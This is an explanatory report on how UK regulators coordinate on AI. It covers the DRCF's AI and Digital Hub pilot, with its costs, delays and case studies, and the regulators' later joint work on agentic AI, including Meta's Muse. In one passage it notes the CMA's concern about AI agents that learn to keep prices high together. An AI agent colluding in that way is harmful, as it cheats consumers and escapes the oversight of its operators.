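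There is similarly little public record of the gap analysis. Clark had welcomed the promise of the analysis in February 2024, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's statement *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step towards addressing AI governance*. By May his committee was warning that no time was left in that Parliament to change regulators' powers, even if the analysis showed a need. It urged the next government to complete the analysis, publish the results and introduce any necessary legislation quickly.

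The new government took a different position in its reply to the MPs, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 10 January 2025. Ministers said that existing regulators were "best placed" to apply rules to AI in most cases, and promised to support them with funding and through a new Regulatory Innovation Office. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, includes both the recommendation to publish the analysis and the government's answer. Wiggin's *Governance of AI* gives much the same account of the reply on overlaps and gaps.

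Neither law firm mentions the steering committee or any findings from the gap analysis, and SCL's shorter summary doesn't either. Summaries can omit such details, but Whittaker was comparing recommendations with replies and would probably have mentioned a finished analysis or a publication date. Ministers had probably let the promise of a separate, published analysis lapse, though officials may have done some of the work internally.

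### The channels that remain

In January 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, answered a written question about what his department was doing to support coordinated AI regulation across regulators. He named the DRCF, the Regulatory Innovation Office and a proposed scheme called the AI Growth Lab, but not the steering committee or CAIRF. The committee's omission is more significant, because the question was about the work DSIT had planned for it. CAIRF's main job is assessing risk, so a minister could reasonably leave it out.

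Regulators also coordinate through bodies that Narayan did not name. The main channels are these:

| Channel | Who takes part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DRCF | CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom | Joint projects and shared expertise on digital regulation |
| Regulatory Innovation Office | A government office working with regulators | Update rules, speed up approvals, help regulators work together |
| AI Growth Lab (a proposal in January 2026) | Several regulators, with companies | Trials of AI products under close supervision |
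| ICO working group on AI | Regulators that the ICO brings together | Discussion of AI across sectors |
| AI and Digital Regulations Service | Care Quality Commission (CQC), Health Research Authority (HRA), MHRA, National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) | Guidance on AI in health and social care |

The health technology service is the most specialised of these. Four bodies launched it in March 2023 for developers and the organisations that adopt their products. A company selling software that reads medical scans may need to deal with all four. The MHRA regulates the device, the HRA oversees research involving patients, NICE advises the NHS on which products are worth using, and the CQC inspects the hospitals that use them. None of the four belongs to the DRCF, so the service covers part of what the forum misses.

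The DRCF also works with regulators outside its four members through a roundtable. In written answers that the UK government published, an advertising regulator called itself an active member of the roundtable and said it felt well connected to partner organisations. A roundtable can help regulators share knowledge, but it does not give outside regulators an equal say in the forum's plans.

None of these bodies appears to have the job of deciding which regulator should lead on a disputed risk. The Lords committee noted in 2024 that regulators belonged to numerous overlapping forums, and thought a central team could make them more coherent. Since then the government has added an office and proposed a testing scheme.

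The newer channels, the Regulatory Innovation Office and the AI Growth Lab, are meant to help companies get useful products through regulation safely. A company that cannot tell which rules apply has a good reason to use them, but someone who has lost money through a badly designed chatbot does not, and the company that sold the chatbot may not either. Finding that kind of problem still depends on CAIRF or a regulator noticing it.

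### The prospects for legislation

In its January 2025 reply, the government promised a law that would set binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful models and give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. Whittaker expected a consultation that spring, citing the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The law was not meant to coordinate regulators, and even if Parliament had passed it at once, the FCA and the ICO would have kept their overlapping remits.

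In 2024 the MPs had asked the government to set out what would trigger legislation, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. They also wanted the government to report to Parliament every quarter on whether its approach was working.

No general AI law appears to have followed. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Lord Holmes called for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" (Hansard, 2026) and asked for a bill based on principles and covering every sector. MPs were still pointing to gaps in the law that November.

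## The AI and Digital Hub pilot

The AI and Digital Hub let a company put one question to all four DRCF members and get one answer. The regulators built it while ministers were still planning the steering committee. It opened in April 2024 and lasted a year. DSIT funded it under the central function, but the regulators, not CAIRF, ran it.

### Why DSIT funded it

Leaving AI to existing regulators creates extra work for companies. A start-up whose product involves personal data, payments and advertising has to find out which regulators are relevant and ask each one separately, and it may get conflicting answers. Before the pilot, the consultancy EY Seren studied what innovators needed from regulators and recommended a single point of contact offering clear, practical support to every type of innovator, according to *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), the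 DRCF's own review of the Hub.

In September 2023 DSIT announced more than £2 million for the service. Ministers wanted companies to launch products sooner, and they also hoped to learn from the pilot. In the March 2023 white paper, they had expected a joint scheme for innovators, then planned as a sandbox, to show how well the regulator-led framework worked and where it needlessly hindered companies. The pilot would also help show whether a permanent service was worthwhile.

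The Hub cost £1,269,248 in total, well below the sum DSIT had announced. Setup cost £256,009. During the pilot year, staff cost about £803,000, and marketing, video, website work, travel and an evaluation together cost about £210,000. The DRCF does not break down the total by funder.

### From application to reply

The DRCF's *AI and Digital Hub* page set four tests for applicants:

- The product, service or business model had to be new, or a new way of doing something.
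- It had to be largely digital or use AI.
- It had to benefit consumers, businesses or the UK economy.
- The company had to have a specific question that fell within the remits of at least two DRCF members.

The hypothetical pensions chatbot would probably have passed, since it raises questions for both the FCA and the ICO. But the DRCF could turn down an idea that was already well established, even if only in another country. The fourth test excluded some companies that needed joint advice, such as those with questions for the ICO and the MHRA, which is not a member of the forum.

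Next, Hub staff worked with the applicant to refine the question. For example, "Is our chatbot legal?" is too broad to get a useful reply, so the applicant could instead ask how much the chatbot may ask about a customer's income, debts and health before it suggests a fund.

Policy and legal specialists from each regulator then wrote the reply, with one regulator leading. For the chatbot, the FCA might have led and the ICO might have written the part on personal data. The group then had to combine the parts into a single text.

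Every regulator involved had to approve that text through its own internal procedure. A project board, with a director from each regulator and one from the DRCF's central team, met every two weeks to settle problems and keep the work moving.

Finally, the company received informal advice and could ask follow-up questions to check its understanding. The advice showed how the regulators that might later investigate the company interpreted their own rules, but it was not legally binding, did not replace a lawyer's opinion and did not certify that the product was lawful. In return, the company had to let the DRCF publish a case study of the question and answer, though it could ask to remain anonymous.

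### A case study: checking a person's age

One of the eight published cases came from a start-up that wanted its process for checking people's ages (age assurance) to meet both online safety and data protection rules. Jones (2025), the DRCF's chief executive, writes in the article *Regulation isn't a roadblock* that the advice explained what the regulators expected and dealt with the risks to children who get into services meant for adults. Jones does not say which regulator gave which part of the advice, but the division follows from their legal duties.

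Under the Online Safety Act, services that allow pornography must use "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom considers whether a method is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Asking people to tick a box to say they are over 18 does not meet this standard. Comparing someone's face with their passport photo can, as can using software that estimates age from a selfie.

The ICO is concerned with what happens to the information. A company must have a lawful reason to collect it, take no more than it needs, keep it secure and delete it when it is no longer necessary. A passport scan proves that someone is an adult, but it also reveals their name, nationality and exact date of birth, which the website doesn't need.

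Both sets of rules affect which age-check method the company chooses. Collecting more information can make a check harder to fool, but it also makes a data leak more damaging. A start-up that asked only Ofcom might keep copies of passports to prove it had done its checks, while one that asked only the ICO might choose a light check that teenagers could easily get round. A system that estimates age from a selfie, tells the website only whether the person is over 18 and then deletes the image has a better chance of satisfying both regulators.

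Fairness also matters to both regulators. If the software often misclassifies adults from one ethnic group as under 18, it shuts them out, which is a weakness under Ofcom's criteria. It also produces inaccurate personal data about them, which is a problem under data protection law.

Another company used AI to make digital services accessible to disabled people and wanted to know what it had to explain about its tools. The first case studies, which the DRCF (2025) announced on 10 February 2025, included advertising for financial products, faults in other companies' software, and the data protection and consumer law that applies to firms helping small businesses adopt AI.

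### What the pilot achieved

The Hub received 30 applications during its one-year pilot. It gave full replies to nine organisations and partial help to another 11. The remaining 10 did not meet the eligibility criteria, gave too little information or stopped responding. Most applicants were small or very small businesses, and most asked about AI, although the Hub was also open to large companies and to questions about other digital products.

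Users reported that they understood the rules better, made decisions with more confidence and saved time and money. One said that without the Hub they would have launched in the UK unaware of the legal requirements. Another company made the UK a priority market after receiving the Hub's advice and put more resources into expanding there. A third told the DRCF that the advice "extended my questions into areas I didn't know I needed to ask about".

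This evidence is weak because it consists of a few users' own accounts, from a group of at most 20, and people who have had free help tend to speak well of it. The DRCF gives no figure for the money saved and does not compare these companies with similar ones that had no advice. The most convincing accounts are from users who learned of rules they had not known about, because that benefit is specific and easy for them to judge.

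Jones was too generous in writing that the Hub had helped 20 young businesses launch their products "quickly, responsibly, and confidently". More than half received only partial help, and by Jones's own account most were still at the idea or early development stage.

The pilot cost about £63,000 for each organisation helped, or £141,000 for each full reply. These averages overstate the cost of the help itself, because they include one-off set-up costs and the work of writing case studies that other companies can use. Even so, the Hub would have needed many more users, or many readers for its case studies, to be good value as a permanent service. The first case studies came out only 18 days before the deadline for new questions, too late to help most other applicants.

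An advertising campaign by the agency 23Red produced 3.1 million views on LinkedIn and a 197% rise in web searches for the Hub. Applications rose noticeably, but the Hub still received only 30 over the year.

### Why replies took so long

The Hub aimed to answer within eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applicants waited between 93 and 169 days, up to three times the target. A start-up with only a few months' cash might have had to launch or give up before the answer arrived.

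Applicants caused some of the delay. Several did not understand the rules well enough to know what to ask, and others could not explain why their question concerned more than one regulator. Hub staff also had trouble arranging meetings with them. The DRCF responded by talking to applicants earlier and publishing an example of a good question and its answer.

Regulators were also still writing some of the guidance the replies depended on. Ofcom, for instance, published its final guidance on highly effective age checks in January 2025, nine months after the Hub opened. It would have been risky to tell a start-up in the summer of 2024 exactly what that guidance would require.

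The four regulators also differed in how much risk they would accept. A regulator that tells a company its plan looks acceptable may find it awkward to take action against that company later, so its lawyers have reason to be cautious. The FCA and the ICO already ran sandboxes and were used to advising companies on unfinished products. Once four sets of lawyers had to agree on each sentence of the advice, the most cautious could slow the rest. Specialists found it easier to settle differences after they began showing one another early drafts.

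The DRCF reports that each accepted applicant received an answer on "all issues we were able to provide a position on", so the regulators may have left out the hardest points. The DRCF also acknowledges that its replies were not yet fully cohesive. This matters more than the delays, because a company most needs joint advice when two regulators read their rules differently.

Nobody at the Hub could settle such a disagreement. In December 2021, a House of Lords committee had recommended giving the DRCF a legal basis and the power to resolve conflicts between its members (Rijo, 2026, *DRCF*). The government refused in March 2022, arguing that this might confuse the regulators' independence and accountability.

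### The independent evaluation

The DRCF commissioned the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES), a consultancy, to assess the pilot. CSES interviewed people, reviewed documents and gathered feedback from those involved. These methods are good for finding out how a service ran and why it was slow, but they cannot show whether the companies did better than they would have without it.

CSES praised how the regulators had organised the project and found that working together had built confidence between them. It was more critical of the late start to publicity and of the gap between what companies expected and what the Hub could deliver.

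CSES recommended keeping the Hub and expanding it modestly. It said staff should sort questions by topic, separate simple ones from complex ones and help applicants with the wording. It also wanted replies in plainer language and more flexibility in the eight-week limit. Sorting the questions could speed up the easy replies, but relaxing the limit would only make the deadline more realistic.

CSES thought a hybrid model would give the best value. The DRCF would keep an improved advice service and add other services, such as "regulatory sprints", short bursts of joint work on a particular problem. A sprint could help a group of companies, whereas each of the Hub's replies began with a single applicant.

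### From individual advice to AI agents

The DRCF launched the Thematic Innovation Hub on 10 October 2025, the day it published its review. The hub's first theme was agentic AI.

In its first six months, the new hub asked for written views and held a webinar, policy sessions and round tables in London and Edinburgh, according to the DRCF (2026). The DRCF's summary mentions no sprints or tailored advice for individual companies. The DRCF had said it would keep offering informal advice, but at first it seems to have put most of its effort into discussion. Discussion reaches more companies for less money, but it is less useful to a company with a difficult question about its own product.

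Companies told the DRCF that agents act much faster than their own checks can follow, and suggested releasing new abilities in stages. They also discussed how long a user's permission should last. For example, if someone asks an agent to find a mortgage, its authority could end once the mortgage is in place. They wanted rules to depend on how much an agent can do by itself, not on whether it is labelled "agentic".

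The DRCF drew on these views in *The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March 2026. All four regulators agreed that existing law applies to AI agents, and that a company remains responsible for complying with it however independently its agent acts. They stressed that the paper was not a statement of policy.

The overlaps are easy to see in an agent that renews a family's home insurance:

- The ICO would want the company to use no more personal data than the task requires, keep records of what the agent did and involve a person in a meaningful way.
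- The FCA would apply the Consumer Duty to any financial firm using the agent and expect good outcomes for customers.
- The CMA would look for misleading claims and unfair terms, and for agents that learn to keep prices high together.
- Ofcom would take an interest if the agent fell under its online safety or telecoms rules.

Suppose an insurer secretly pays the company behind the agent for each sale. The family may receive misleading information, which concerns the CMA, and end up with a worse policy, which concerns the FCA. If the agent used the family's data to steer them towards that insurer, the ICO also has an interest. The four regulators had agreed that all their rules applied, but that does not settle which of them should act first.

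### Meta's Muse

The question became practical in the autumn of 2026, as large technology companies prepared to offer personal AI agents in the UK. On 30 October the regulators issued a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how the law applies and how they would work together. The ICO had become the Information Commission a month earlier and kept the same functions.

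On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers about their joint work and what they expected of companies. The regulators said that some firms had talked to them early, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore thought the regulators were ahead of the government, which, as far as he knew, had published no position on agents that use public services on people's behalf.

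Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November. According to the CMA (2026), Meta had told it of the plans several weeks before, and after discussions Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA had also prepared for such products with the other DRCF members. It published joint advice for consumers with the ICO, and an online form where people can report problems with AI agents to the regulators.

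The FCA published its own expectations the same day. It warned that an agent might need authorisation at launch, or might come under financial regulation later as its maker adds features (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). It was most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions at speed.

The change to Meta's terms is the clearest practical result of this work so far, although the CMA did not describe the new wording. It came through consumer law, which the CMA enforces itself, so the four regulators did not have to agree on a single text as they had in the Hub. The pilot may have helped by getting their staff used to working together. But the CMA and the ICO had cooperated over Google's cookies before the Hub existed, so they might have managed this without the pilot.

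### Whether the lessons reached CAIRF

The DRCF's review of the pilot mentions neither CAIRF nor DSIT, even though DSIT funded the Hub. The project board it describes had no member from government. The April 2026 summary of the work on agents also does not mention CAIRF or the AI Risk Register. As the funder, DSIT probably received reports on the pilot, and an official could have passed them on, but neither document shows that the lessons reached CAIRF.

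Some of the Hub's material would have been useful to the team. The 30 applications gave a small sample of where companies found the rules confusing. Any point on which the regulators could not take a position might have revealed a gap between their remits, and DSIT wanted the register to find such gaps. But the applications were a poor guide to the most serious risks, because companies chose to apply, had to show that their product was beneficial, and mostly asked how to comply with the law rather than what harm they might cause.

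The DRCF's work on agents is closer to CAIRF's. Its 2026 paper covers only risks that DRCF members have the powers and expertise to address, and leaves wider societal harms to others. CAIRF's register includes those wider harms, such as loss of control of AI systems, so the two bodies each had information that the other lacked.

In the November letter, the regulators described their work directly to the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the AI minister (DRCF, 2026). Any of these ministers' offices could have forwarded the letter to CAIRF, but the regulators could warn ministers without CAIRF's help.
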